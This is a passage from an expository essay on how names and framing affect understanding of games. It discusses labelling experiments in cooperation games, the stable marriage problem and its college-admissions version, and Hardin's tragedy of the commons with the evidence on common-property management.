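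A simpler explanation is that the gap between the names may have arisen by chance. Bernold and colleagues held only two sessions for each name, and players met new partners from their own session in every round. A few people who contributed little at the start could therefore lower everyone's contributions in that session. As a result, the 44 people who played under the plain name, and the 48 under each of the others, provide less evidence than the same number of people who had not played with one another.

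### How large the effect is

Bernold and colleagues collected eleven earlier experiments, all with real money. The table shows the eight for which they list the size of the difference. A positive number means people cooperated or contributed more under the first name. For public goods games, the difference is a share of what players could contribute.

| Year | Game | Names compared | Players | Difference in points |
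|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Prisoner's dilemma, 7 rounds | Community, Wall Street | 48 | +34.6 |
| 2012 | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Stock Market | 448 | +18.5 |
| 2015 | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Banker | 52 | −8.9 |
| 2020 | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Stock Exchange | 204 | +10.7 |
| 2004 | Public goods | Community, neutral | 40 | +20.7 |
| 2009 | Public goods | Community, Stock Exchange | 93 | −0.5 |
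| 2014 | Public goods | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | 528 | +8.7 |
| 2018 | Public goods | Tax Avoidance, neutral | 95 | −2 |

The 2014 row is Eriksson and Strimling's third study. Its total of 528 includes people who played the game with no name attached, so the comparison between the two names involved far fewer people.

There doesn't seem to be a meta-analysis of experiments on the names of games. A crude substitute is to average the four prisoner's dilemma results, weighted by the number of players, which gives a gap of between 15 and 16 points in favour of "Community", less than half the gap at Stanford. Ellingsen's experiment, the nearest thing to a large replication, has 60% of the players, so the average mostly reflects its result. Experiments that found no effect may also have gone unpublished.

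The public goods results are weaker, and none of the collection's comparisons with a neutral name was significant at the 5% level. Zhong and colleagues did find an effect compared with a version without labels, but their experiment is not in the collection, and they labelled the choices and outcomes as well as the game.

*Taking games* (Flage, 2025) is a meta-analysis of a different change of description, covering 39 experiments and 7,262 decisions by dictators. In some versions the dictator started with the money and could give some away, and in others the recipient started with it and the dictator could take some. Dictators left the recipient about 27.5% of the money in the giving version and 35.5% in the taking version. This 8-point difference is well supported, but the change goes beyond a label because it alters who seems to own the money at the start.

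### From players to researchers

These experiments provide no direct evidence that a name leads researchers to wrong conclusions about a game. Nobody was asked to analyse a game. The players were mostly students or people recruited online, who had a short time to make a choice for modest sums. A game theorist studying the same matrix can write down the payoffs, check which options are dominant and take as long as necessary.

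The explanation by Ellingsen and colleagues also makes it unlikely that the effect transfers directly to research. If a name works by helping people guess what a partner will do, it should make no difference to someone proving a theorem alone. A researcher choosing a topic does have to guess what colleagues will read and work on, and a familiar name might help with that, as "Byzantine" may have helped the people who adopted it before Lamport's paper was in print. But that is only an analogy, and experiments on pairs of students can't test it.

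Researchers are more like the dormitory advisers and flight instructors than like the players. The advisers and instructors considered the game from outside, knew its name, and underestimated how much the name would matter. Experimenters who choose a title for their instructions could easily make the same mistake.

Researchers who compare cooperation rates from different laboratories have the most practical reason to care about names. A 15-point difference could come from the players' characters or cultures, or from the wording of their instructions. That difference is almost as large as the 18-point gap Khadjavi and Lange found between inmates and students, who all chose between options labelled A and B.

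## Stable marriages: how a special case comes to stand for the general problem

A name can also determine which version of a problem people think of. Most people who have heard of the stable marriage problem know it as a puzzle about couples, but the paper that introduced it is mainly about college admissions and uses marriage as a simpler case.

### Colleges before couples

*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley 2013, a reprint of their 1962 paper) begins with a college that has room for only some of its applicants. Some of the students it admits will probably go elsewhere, so it has to make more offers than it has places and guess how many more. Applicants have to guess too. A student with an offer from one college and a place on the waiting list of a better one must decide whether to accept the offer or wait.

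Suppose instead that every student ranks the colleges, every college ranks the students, and somebody uses these rankings to assign students to places. An assignment is *unstable* if some student prefers another college to her own and that college prefers her to one of its assigned students, because the two could then break the assignment without anyone else's agreement. Otherwise, the assignment is *stable*.

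To find out whether a stable assignment always exists, Gale and Shapley looked first at the case with equal numbers of applicants and colleges and one place at each college. They admit that this case is "highly unnatural" for colleges, and say that another "story" fits it better. A community has *n* men and *n* women, and each person ranks everyone of the opposite sex as a marriage partner. The marriages are unstable if some man and woman prefer each other to their spouses.

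After the marriages, Gale and Shapley return to colleges with any number of places, and their second theorem is about applicants. They say that the marriage problem had taken them into "the world of mathematical make-believe". But they also recommend the marriage theorem to teachers, as a proof in ordinary English with no formulas and hardly any counting, which may help explain why so many people remember the marriages. The abstract of a later survey, *Matching markets*, describes the 1962 model as one in which boys and girls want to find partners, and mentions colleges only when it gives the 1962 paper's title.

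### Proposals, round by round

Gale and Shapley prove that a stable set of marriages always exists by giving a procedure that finds one. Each man first proposes to the woman he likes best. A woman with more than one proposal rejects all but her favourite, whom she keeps waiting in case somebody better comes along. The rejected men propose to their next choices, and the women choose again. When every woman has a proposal, each marries the man she has kept. Economists call this procedure *deferred acceptance*.

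The following example comes from the economist Alvin Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, with names in place of his symbols.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam** | Eve | Dora | Fay |
| **Ben** | Dora | Eve | Fay |
| **Carl** | Dora | Eve | Fay |
| **Dora** | Adam | Ben | Carl |
| **Eve** | Carl | Adam | Ben |
| **Fay** | Adam | Ben | Carl |

1. Adam proposes to Eve, and Ben and Carl both propose to Dora. Dora keeps Ben and rejects Carl.
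2. Carl proposes to Eve, who prefers him to Adam and rejects Adam.
3. Adam proposes to Dora, who prefers him to Ben and rejects Ben.
4. Ben proposes to Eve, who keeps Carl.
5. Ben proposes to Fay, who has had no other proposal.

Adam marries Dora, Carl marries Eve, and Ben marries Fay. Three couples never need more than five rounds, since the maximum for *n* couples is *n*² − 2*n* + 2.

Ben would rather have Dora or Eve, but he has already asked both, and each has a man she likes better. The general proof works the same way. If John prefers Mary to his own wife, he must have proposed to Mary earlier, and she must have rejected him for somebody she preferred. A woman only replaces a man with one she likes better, so Mary prefers her husband to John, and she and John won't leave their spouses for each other.

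### The best stable partner

The same preferences can allow several stable sets of marriages. In an example by Gale and Shapley, the men α, β and γ each have a different first choice among the women A, B and C, and each woman ranks last the man who ranks her first. Three of the six possible sets of marriages are stable.

| Marriages | Each man gets his | Each woman gets her |
|---|---|---|
| α and A, β and B, γ and C | First choice | Third choice |
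| α and B, β and C, γ and A | Second choice | Second choice |
| α and C, β and A, γ and B | Third choice | First choice |

If the men propose, each proposes to a different woman, so the procedure stops after one round with the marriages in the top row. If the women propose, it stops with the marriages in the bottom row.

Each proposer always gets the best partner he could have in any stable set of marriages. Call a woman *possible* for a man if at least one stable set pairs them. Suppose a man is rejected by a woman who is possible for him, and take the first time this happens. Mary rejects Peter in favour of John, although some stable set pairs her with Peter. In that set John has a different wife, who is therefore possible for him. No woman who is possible for John has rejected him yet, and he proposes in order of preference, so he likes Mary better than this wife. Mary likes John better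 than Peter. John and Mary would therefore leave their spouses for each other, which contradicts the assumption that the set is stable.

Each woman gets the worst husband she could have in any stable set of marriages. If Mary, who is married to John, had a husband she liked less in another stable set, John would also have a wife he liked less there, because Mary is the best wife he can have in any stable set. Mary and John would then leave their spouses for each other, so that set would not be stable.

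### Lying to the matchmaker

The procedure relies on lists that people write themselves. When men propose, no man can do better by submitting a false list, whatever lists the others submit. Roth proved this in 1982. Lester Dubins and David Freedman had shown in 1981 that no group of men can submit false lists that leave every one of them better off.

Women can gain by refusing men they would otherwise accept. If the men propose in the example of α, β and γ, but A refuses everyone except β, all three women get their first choices. A rejects α, who proposes to B. B then drops β, who proposes to C, and the rejections continue until β has only A left to ask.

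By letting men propose, a matchmaker can therefore guarantee that they won't regret being honest about their preferences. Anyone who thinks of college admissions as a larger version of marriage will expect the same guarantee for colleges that make the offers.

### Why colleges are different

Roth (1985) showed that it doesn't hold. In a small example adapted from his later paper, Adam and Ben become two places at a college called North, Carl becomes the only place at a college called South, and Dora, Eve and Fay become applicants.

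| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North (two places)** | Eve | Dora | Fay |
| **South (one place)** | Dora | Eve | Fay |
| **Dora** | North | South | |
| **Eve** | South | North | |
| **Fay** | North | South | |

When the colleges make the offers, North offers places to Eve and Dora, and South offers its place to Dora. Dora keeps North's offer, so South offers its place to Eve. Eve prefers South and drops North, which then offers her place to Fay. North ends with Dora and Fay, and South with Eve.

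No other assignment is stable. When colleges make the offers, each student gets the worst college she could have in any stable assignment. Here all three students get their first choices, so no stable assignment can give them anything else.

Now suppose North falsely claims it would never admit Dora. She can then go only to South, which likes her best, so every stable assignment puts her there and sends Eve and Fay to North. North has swapped Dora for Eve, whom it prefers. The true lists and the false ones each allow only one stable assignment, so North gains by lying under any procedure that always produces a stable assignment, even one in which the students apply and the colleges choose.

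South gains too, because it gets Dora instead of Eve. Both colleges therefore prefer an unstable assignment to the best stable one. This can't happen to the men in the marriage problem, where no set of marriages, stable or not, is better for every man than the one that results when the men propose.

The two versions differ because North owns both places. When Ben proposed to Dora, he drove Carl to Eve, who dropped Adam. Ben had no reason to care about Adam's loss, but North does. By not competing for Dora, it keeps Eve and fills its other place with Fay as before.

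Roth's own proof uses three colleges and four students. A college with two places gets its third and fourth choices if it is honest, and its second and fourth if it claims that its first and third are unacceptable. Because colleges' lists rank only individual students, Roth has to assume something about how colleges compare groups. He calls a college's preferences *responsive* if, of two groups that differ in a single student, it always prefers the group with the student it ranks higher. This assumption is enough for North to prefer Eve and Fay to Dora and Fay.

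If students apply and colleges provisionally hold their best applicants, no student can gain by submitting a false preference list. This guarantee carries over from the marriage problem because each student wants only one college, as each man wants only one wife.

### What Roth corrected

Roth says that researchers, himself included, had come to regard the marriage and college admissions problems as virtually equivalent. He had made what he calls "an incautious comment of this sort" in an earlier paper. Dubins and Freedman had tried to extend their result to colleges, and David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor had sketched a proof in 1983 that the problems were equivalent.

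Gale and Sotomayor replaced a college that has, say, 50 places with 50 copies of it, each with one place and the same preferences. Every applicant then lists the copies one after another where the college used to be. The stable assignments of the two versions correspond exactly, so the method proves that a stable assignment of applicants to colleges always exists. They then made what they called "the usual change of scenario" and treated colleges and applicants as men and women.

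Treating a college as several copies of a man doesn't work for questions about what the college prefers or whether it will lie. A college fills in one list for all its copies, so it should be compared to a group of men. Dubins and Freedman's theorem about groups shows only that the men can't all gain by lying. In the example, the lie improves one of North's places, from Dora to Eve, and leaves Fay in the other. A group of men could do that too, but the man who still had Fay would have no reason to help, whereas a college benefits from an improvement to either place.

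The marriage story isn't the only cause of this mistake. The method of copies is ordinary mathematics, and somebody could have made the same error with employers who each had one vacancy. Roth traces the confusion to a gap in the usual statement of the college problem, which didn't specify how colleges compare groups of students. But the story probably made the gap harder to notice, because people thinking about monogamous marriage don't have to ask whether a man would prefer his first and fourth choices to his second and third.

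Gale and Shapley avoided the mistake. They proved their result about the best stable assignment only for applicants, and remarked that the college problem lacks the symmetry of marriage.

### Two fixed sides

In the marriage story, the participants also form two groups, and every match joins one member of each. The theorem depends on this assumption. In the same paper, Gale and Shapley describe a roommate problem in which anyone may share with anyone. If Ali's first choice is Bo, Bo's is Cy, Cy's is Ali, and all three rank Dan last, then no pairing is stable.

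Somebody has to share with Dan. If Ali does, Ali and Cy move in together, because Cy prefers Ali to Bo and Ali prefers anybody to Dan. That leaves Bo with Dan. But Ali prefers Bo to Cy, so Ali and Bo move in together, which leaves Cy with Dan. Bo prefers Cy to Ali, so Bo and Cy move in together and Ali ends up with Dan again, so no arrangement is stable.

Roth describes a later theorem by Hernán Abeledo and Garth Isaak about why the two groups matter. A rule about who may match with whom can guarantee a stable result for all possible preferences only if the participants can be divided into two groups so that every permitted match is between them. Mathematicians call this arrangement *bipartite*, and LiCalzi (2022) used the word in the title of *Bipartite choices*, his retrospective on the 1962 paper.

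Readers who know the problem only through the story of men and women are unlikely to notice that the guarantee of a stable matching assumes two separate groups, because the division looks like a fact about marriage. Where people may marry someone of the same sex, marriage doesn't require that division. A group of gay men looking for husbands has the structure of the roommates problem, so a stable matching may not exist.

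Medical students who are married to each other usually want jobs in the same place, so each couple ranks pairs of hospitals. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth 1984) gives an example with two couples and four hospitals, each with one job, in which all 24 ways of filling the jobs are unstable. The participants still form two sides, but the theorem that a stable matching always exists fails because the couples choose jointly, whereas everyone in the marriage story chooses alone.

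### The men who propose

In textbooks the men usually propose, so they get their best stable partners and the women get their worst. People often read this as a finding about courtship. In the comments on the blog post *Inoffensive stable matching* (2011), Paul Beame calls the example educational because it implies that very traditional norms would still unfairly favour men. Another commenter, K, finds it "mildly feminist" because it encourages women to take the initiative.

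The theorem supports neither lesson. "Men" and "women" are labels for the two sides, and exchanging them changes nothing, as Gale and Shapley point out. Proposing is an advantage only in comparison with other stable matchings, and sometimes there are no others. In the example of five rounds, Adam, Ben and Carl did all the proposing and got their second, third and second choices, while Dora and Eve got their first choices and Fay her second. The same couples would have married if the women had proposed. To apply the theorem to courtship, somebody would have to show that real people fully rank their potential partners, propose in that order, and keep suitors waiting until everyone has finished.

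### Marriage or matching

In *Inoffensive stable matching*, the computer scientist Glencora Borradaile objects to teaching the problem as an exercise in "sexist coupling" of men with women, since people use the algorithm to assign children to schools and medical students to hospitals. She likes to open her graduate algorithms course with the problem, but every treatment she found online and in the textbooks in her office had men getting their best matches and women their worst. She posted lecture notes that match candidates to jobs, and asked somebody to rename the Wikipedia page on the problem from "stable marriage" to "stable matching", which is now its title.

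In *Stable Matching* (2017), Gonzalez Santillan, a student, analysed the language of several texts on the problem and described it as a "heteronormative mathematical bijection", a bijection being a one-to-one pairing of two sets. She states the problem without people, as a pairing of set A with set B, but still calls the members of A *m* and those of B *w*.

Some teachers keep the couples and change who proposes. One commenter on Borradaile's post tosses a coin in class to decide which sex proposes, and several others reverse the roles. Atri Rudra, who lets the women propose, suspects that this is just as sexist. Reversing the roles answers the complaint that women always lose, but it keeps the assumption that every match is between a man and a woman.

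Dan Spielman gives the best defence of the old version. He felt uncomfortable the first time he taught it and now treats it with mockery, but he finds that people understand the algorithm intuitively when it is about men and women. The marriage version also gets students talking in the first week and attracts some from other subjects, and "unstable" needs no explanation when it describes a marriage. Nobody in this exchange measured whether students learn faster from couples than from jobs, or how many students the couples put off, so both sides rely on their own teaching experience.

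Another advantage of the name "stable marriage" is that it refers to only one version of the problem, with two sides and one partner each. "Stable matching" could also refer to matching students with colleges or pairing roommates, and a reader who learns a theorem under that name may not notice that it applies only to the marriage version. A teacher can avoid this by stating the two conditions. Popular writers use both names. Scientific American gives them side by side, then explains the problem through a dating show with five men and five women, all with heterosexual preferences.

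### Hospitals already had the algorithm

American hospitals had been using an equivalent procedure for about ten years when Gale and Shapley published theirs. Roth traces it to hospitals' competition for new doctors. Hospitals had been hiring earlier and earlier, until by 1944 they were making appointments two years before the jobs began. Medical schools stopped this by withholding information about their students until an agreed date. Hospitals then pressed students to answer at once, before a better offer could arrive, and in 1949 the American Hospital Association rejected a waiting period of even 12 hours as too long.

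The medical associations agreed to have a central office match students and hospitals from ranked lists, and tested a method in 1950. Student representatives noticed that the method could penalize a student for giving first place to a hospital that was out of reach. It first matched students and hospitals that had put each other in the top rank, and considered students' second choices only later, when those hospitals might already have filled their jobs. The organizers replaced the method before the first real match, in the 1951–52 season.

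The replacement repeatedly searches the lists for matches, makes them provisionally, and deletes the options each match rules out. Although it involves no proposals, Roth proved that it always gives the same result as Gale and Shapley's procedure with the hospitals proposing. The organizers claimed that nobody could do better than to submit an honest list. That was wrong for students, who were on the receiving side, though they could never gain by lying about their first choice. It was also wrong for hospitals with more than one job to fill, for the reason that applies to North.

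The marriage story therefore did not bring the algorithm into use in hospitals, although the 1962 paper did influence later systems, including those that assign children to schools in Boston and New York. People could also think of the algorithm without the story. Roth reports that Elliott Peranson and a colleague worked it out again in the 1970s "over a couple of beers", while Peranson was preparing a talk about medical school admissions. Peranson had tried examples of the 1950 method, which he believed the hospitals still used, and found that it didn't work well.

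The story did help bring the two groups together. Gale first learned of the hospitals' system in 1976, from a physician who had heard his talk on the marriage problem. Gale sent the 1962 paper to one of the system's administrators, and as far as Roth could tell, nobody who ran the system had known of the theory until then.

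## The tragedy of the commons: how a parable becomes a claim about the world

People soon applied Garrett Hardin's story about herdsmen to real fisheries, forests and pastures. Many readers took it as a description of what always happens to shared resources, and as a reason to put them under government control or divide them among private owners.

### Cattle and fish before Hardin

William Forster Lloyd, an economist at Oxford, discussed cattle in two lectures on population in 1833. He asked why the cattle on a common were so stunted, and why the common was so much barer than the enclosed fields next to it. When a farmer adds a cow to his own field, she eats grass that his other cattle would have eaten, but on a common she mostly eats grass that other people's cattle would have eaten. Lloyd thought the labour market was also a common, because everyone who was born could enter it.

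H. Scott Gordon's *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954) is about fishing and leaves out human population. Gordon argued that most of what people call overexploitation in fishing comes from the lack of any economic rent, which is the surplus left after covering the cost of fishing.

Suppose that each boat on a fishing ground costs 4 a day to run and catches fish worth 10 − *b* a day, where *b* is the number of boats. Suppose also that the fish breed fast enough to replace these catches.

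| Boats | Catch per boat | Total catch | Total cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Three boats produce the largest surplus. But the owner of a fourth boat can earn 2 after costs, so he joins. His boat reduces the catch of each of the other three by 1, so they lose 3 in total and the fishery is worse off by 1. Boats keep joining until the sixth, which only covers its costs. The fishermen then spend 24 a day to catch fish worth 24. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, quotes Gordon's remark that this is "why fishermen are not wealthy" even though the sea is so rich.

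The fish survive in this example. Every day, six boats can land nearly as much as the largest possible catch. The loss is the boats, fuel and labour that people could have used for something else.

### The herdsman and the freedom to have children

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, asked readers to "picture a pasture open to all". He wrote that such an arrangement may work for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals low. Once life becomes more stable, each herdsman keeps adding animals to his herd, because he gets all the profit from each one and bears only part of the damage from overgrazing. Together, the herdsmen ruin the pasture.

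Hardin was mainly interested in human population growth. Karpoff describes the paper as "first and foremost a Malthusian polemic", after Malthus, the economist who argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Hardin's commons was the earth. In one of his headings he called the freedom to breed "intolerable", and he wanted people to give it up very soon.

The comparison between cattle and children is weak in one respect. Karpoff cites Tierney, who pointed out that a herdsman profits from every cow he adds, whereas parents have to feed, house and educate a child. Hardin had a partial answer. He objected to letting people have as many children as they like while giving every child an equal claim on shared resources, because other people then pay part of the cost of each child. How much they pay depends on families and taxes, and can't be worked out from the parable.

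Hardin wrote the story to support an argument for population control. According to Karpoff, readers now largely ignore that argument, but Hardin's account of the commons is still hugely influential.

### One more animal

Suppose an extra animal brings its owner a benefit of 1 and does damage of *c*, which *n* herders share equally. The owner gains 1 − *c*/*n*, so he adds the animal if *c* is less than *n*. The group gains 1 and loses *c*, so it is worse off if *c* is greater than 1. When *c* is between 1 and *n*, each herder therefore adds an animal that leaves the group worse off.

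With ten herders and *c* = 4, a herder who adds an animal gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The other nine lose 0.4 each, or 3.6 in all, so the group loses 3. Adding an animal is a dominant strategy because it leaves the herder 0.6 better off whatever the others do. If all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 4, and so is 3 worse off than if nobody had added any.

With two herders and *c* = 1.5, each extra animal costs each herder 0.75.

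| | Column refrains | Column adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row refrains** | 0, 0 | −0.75, 0.25 |
| **Row adds** | 0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −0.5 |

So T = 0.25, R = 0, P = −0.5 and S = −0.75, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. It would not be one if *c* were 4, because each of the two herders would bear half the damage from his own animal, lose 1 overall by adding it, and leave the pasture alone. With ten herders and the same *c*, each would bear only a tenth of the damage from his own animal and gain 0.6 by adding it, so the dilemma would return.

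The psychologist Robyn Dawes proved that the connection with the prisoner's dilemma also holds for larger groups. *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making* (Dawes, 1974) describes a game called the commons dilemma, in which a player who defects gains *d* and the group pays a fine of *d* + λ, shared equally among its *N* members. In the herders' case, *d* is 1 and the fine is *c*. Dawes requires *d* to be greater than λ/(*N* − 1), which here means that *c* is less than *n*.

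He shows that this game is identical to one in which each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with every other player at once and makes a single choice for all of them. The small games must be *separable*, which means that the effect of a player's choice on himself and on his partner doesn't depend on what the partner does. The trade of caps between Bill and Rose is separable, since keeping a cap is always worth 1 to its owner and giving it away is always worth 2 to the other person. With ten herders and *c* = 4, each herder plays nine such games. In each game, a herder who adds an animal gains 1/15 and his partner loses 2/5, so he gains 0.6 over the nine games.

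Dawes also gives an example in which ten people each own a 1,000-pound bull, and adding an eleventh bull would reduce every animal to 900 pounds. An owner who adds it has 1,800 pounds of bull instead of 1,000, and the other nine owners lose 900 pounds between them. The group's total falls by only 100 pounds, from 10,000 to 9,900, because 800 of the 900 pounds are transferred to the owner who added the bull.

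Dawes found the same principle in soldiers who flee from a battle, and in people who squeeze high payments out of insurance companies and so raise everybody's premiums. He noted that researchers would have to find out whether people behave differently when the same game is presented in different ways, a question "of interest at least to propagandists".

### Why the herdsman never stops

Gordon's fishery has a different formal structure from the herders' game. A herder with *c* = 4 and nine neighbours gains 0.6 from an extra animal, however many animals are already on the pasture. In the fishery, the fourth boat earns 2, the fifth earns 1, the sixth earns nothing, and a seventh would lose money. Joining is not a dominant option there, because whether it is profitable depends on how many boats have already joined.

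Hardin's herdsman increases his herd "without limit" because Hardin assumes that the profit from adding another animal never falls. Karpoff, following Gordon, objects that real herders would stop when an extra animal no longer covered its cost. The economist Partha Dasgupta had made a similar objection in *The Control of Resources* (1982). He remarked that few passages so short and so famous contain as many errors, and pointed out that the cost of animals limits how many each herdsman will want to put on the pasture.

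Even if the objection is right, the herders may do badly. Six boats still waste the whole value of Gordon's fishery. But whether the boats also destroy the fish depends on how quickly the fish breed, and whether herders ruin a pasture depends on how the grass recovers from grazing. Hardin's argument that each man has a reason to add an animal doesn't settle this, so his conclusion that ruin is inevitable also depends on a biological fact he took for granted.

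### What the pasture adds

In Hardin's arithmetic, herders can only add an animal or not add one. His story makes these limits look like facts about people who share land.

| In the story | What people who share a pasture may do |
|---|---|
| Nobody owns the pasture, and anyone may use it | Keep strangers out |
| The herdsmen never speak to one another | Meet, complain and make agreements |
| There are no rules | Set quotas and fine people who exceed them |
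| Each man is "locked into a system" | Sell animals, move away or find other work |

The first three matter most because they affect the payoffs. If the ten herders with *c* = 4 agree on a fine of 1 for every extra animal, a herder who adds one gains 0.6 but pays 1, so he no longer wants to add it. Even if each herder had to pay 1 a season for a guard to collect the fines, that would be much better than losing 3.

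A defender of Hardin can reply that somebody has to set up a rule for sharing the pasture, and each herder would rather leave the work and expense to the others. Setting up the rule is then another dilemma of the same kind. Nobody can work out from the story whether people get past it, so researchers had to study people who actually share pastures, forests and fisheries.

### Open access and common property

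In *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy* (1975), the agricultural economists S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop complained that their colleagues used "common property" both for resources open to anyone, such as fish on the high seas, and for resources reserved for a group, such as a village's meadow. They argued that common property is "not everybody's property". It belongs to a group of owners who have equal rights to use it and may keep everyone else out. They thought it self-contradictory to call fish that nobody owns common property.

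The confusion of common property with open access predates Hardin's parable. The critics who pointed it out were targeting a body of theory that economists had built up over twenty years, and Gordon had already put "common-property" in the title of a paper about open fisheries. But Hardin probably made the mistake easier, because he took the village common, which had owners and rules, and described it as a pasture open to all.

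In a 1990 review with the same main title as Hardin's paper, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Feeny, Berkes and colleagues sorted property arrangements for shared resources into four kinds.

| Arrangement | Who controls use | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Nobody | Whalers depleted several stocks of whales in the open ocean |
| Private property | An owner | Owners often manage to keep others out, but landowners above a shared pool of oil have raced to pump it first |
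| Communal property | A defined group of users | Japanese fishing communities with exclusive legal rights to coastal waters provide many successful cases |
| State property | The government | Governments often control use adequately, but Nepal lost forest faster after the state took it over |

Feeny and colleagues counted a case as successful if people used the resource without reducing what later generations could get from it. They traced many misunderstandings to the assumption that common property is the same as open access, and found that Hardin's prediction of inevitable overuse follows from that assumption. They also found that the evidence generally supports him when access is open.

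### The English commons

Cox (1985) explains in *No Tragedy on the Commons* that medieval English commons were open only to people who had inherited or been granted the right to use them. Hardin's pasture is open to all, but it resembles the commons of English villages, so readers who know a little history may suppose he was describing them.

Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop describe the rules that European villagers followed. Everyone began and ended the grazing season on the same dates and grazed animals only by day. Each owner needed enough feed of his own to keep his animals at night and through the rest of the year, which limited the size of his herd. Where overgrazing was still a danger, each user got a quota, for example one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. The English called this "stinting".

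Stinting is evidence against Hardin's explanation of how commons lasted so long. He thought that wars, poaching and disease had kept the pressure on the land low. But villagers introduced quotas because the pressure had risen, so at least some of them saw the danger Hardin describes and did something about it.

The commons did decline, and scholars disagree somewhat about why. Cox blames widespread abuse of the rules, along with land reforms and the industrial revolution. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop say overgrazing was not a cause of enclosure, in which landlords turned shared land into private land. In their account, feudal lords wanted the land for sheep because wool had become profitable. They call the peasants' loss of their rights "the true 'tragedy of the commons'".

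Abuse of the rules is the part of Cox's explanation that best fits Hardin's story. Lloyd evidently thought in 1833 that everyone knew commons were bare, and some English herders probably did put too many animals on the land. But England and Wales still had 1.5 million acres of commons in 1975, and people grazed most of that land much as they had for centuries.

Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop also report a comparison that is closer to an experiment. In parts of western Germany and Switzerland, some villages divided their common forests among the villagers and others kept them whole. Many of the undivided forests became municipal forests, some of them among the best examples of forest management. The private woodlots were mostly too small to manage well, and they deteriorated until governments stepped in. The forests may have differed from the start, since villages chose whether to divide them,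 but the result is the opposite of what Hardin's readers would expect.

### Users who made their own rules

Feeny and colleagues write that where a community holds property together, successfully excluding outsiders is "the rule rather than the exception." Lobster fishermen in Maine defend territories that have no legal standing, even though Americans strongly believe in free access to the sea. Local fishermen and hunters in such communities sometimes use threats and secret violence to keep outsiders away.

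Changes within one place are better evidence than a list of successes. Amerindian communities around James Bay, in northern Canada, lost control of their hunting and fishing lands when outsiders moved in, and the system collapsed. It recovered each time the communities managed to exclude outsiders again, at least twice after the start of the nineteenth century. In Nepal, the government, alarmed by deforestation, nationalized the forests in 1957, including many that had belonged to villages. Villagers who had lost control now had a reason to cut wood before somebody else did, and deforestation sped up. The government began to restore communal rights in 1976.

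Elinor Ostrom collected many more cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter, and villagers were still using it in the twentieth century. Fishermen at Alanya, in Turkey, had been fighting over the best places to fish. Their cooperative then listed the places, and every September the licensed fishermen drew lots for them. Each boat moved one place along every day, so everybody got a turn at the good ones. A fisherman who found someone in his place knew at once who was cheating, which largely solved the problem of who should act as guard.

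Ostrom included failures too, such as the Turkish fisheries at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir, where fishermen did not manage to limit the catch. Ostrom (1999) wrote that field studies worldwide had found local groups devising their own arrangements, sometimes with outside help, but that some dilemmas had "continued unabated".

These cases refute the claim that people who share a resource must ruin it. They are much weaker evidence of how often people succeed, because arrangements that last for centuries leave records and attract anthropologists, while a village that ruined its pasture in twenty years may have left nothing to study. Feeny and colleagues also list conditions that break communal systems down, including new markets, population growth, and powerful people who take the resource for themselves.

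### "Unmanaged"

Hardin answered his critics in *Science* in 1998, thirty years after his original paper. He wrote that, judging by their criticism, his most serious mistake had been to leave out the adjective "unmanaged". He included the word in his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, where he wrote that an unmanaged commons "inevitably ends in ruin" in a world of limited wealth and unlimited desires.

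This correction greatly narrows the scope of the story. Stinted English pastures, Törbel and Alanya all had rules, so none of them is a counterexample to the corrected claim. The correction also means that the paper's most famous sentence, "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", is false of most places that people have called commons.

Hardin conceded less about who can do the managing. Feeny and colleagues report that in a 1978 paper he recognized two general solutions, private enterprise and government control, and presumably no others. Adding the word "unmanaged" to "commons" does not introduce a third solution, in which the users govern themselves. But in 1968 Hardin had also called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", which fairly describes fishermen who draw lots and police one another. He seems to have had the idea without noticing that people were already practicing it.

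The corrected claim is also harder to test. If a pasture survives, a defender of the claim can always find some custom to count as management, and if the pasture fails, he can say the management was not real. To avoid this, a researcher would need to decide which commons count as managed before learning whether they survived. Even then, "inevitably" would be too strong, because Gordon's fishermen have no management and may still leave enough fish in the sea.

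### From the pasture to policy

It's much easier to find officials and campaigners who cite Hardin than a policy that would have been different without him. In an article that a blog later reposted as *coping with tragedies of commons* (2013), Ostrom wrote that many policy analysts, scholars and public officials agreed with Hardin that users were trapped and that outside authorities therefore had to impose rules on them. She was describing what people believed, but to show that Hardin caused a policy, a historian would need evidence that officials learned the argument from him and would otherwise have done something else.

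Nepal nationalized its forests eleven years before Hardin published his paper, although the policy looks like a textbook application of it. Officials were also making the argument about fish long before 1968. Karpoff quotes two American government biologists who reported on Alaska's fisheries in 1919. They explained that a canning company that spared some fish would only be leaving them for its competitors, and that companies would protect the fisheries if the government leased or assigned fishing rights to them.

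Feeny and colleagues report a more direct link, citing Matthews, who showed in 1988 that people had used Hardin's argument in making policy for the fisheries of Atlantic Canada. This shows that the argument was present when people made the decisions, which most accounts don't establish. But Canadian officials could have found the same reasoning in Gordon, who was Canadian and wrote about fishing. A royal commission on the fisheries of British Columbia started from "the common property nature of the fisheries", which is his vocabulary.

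Karpoff claims that Hardin's paper has had a "profound impact" on government policies. His main example is the 200-mile zone off its coast that the United States reserved for its own control in 1976. Supporters expected the zone to save fish stocks by reducing foreign fishing. Overfishing continued because American boats still competed with one another for the same fish. Karpoff says the continued overfishing puzzled policymakers who knew Hardin's work but not Gordon's, and he attributes this to Hardin's emphasis on too many users rather than on missing rights. But he doesn't show that supporters got their expectation from Hardin, and a government could want foreign boats out of its waters without any theory of the commons.

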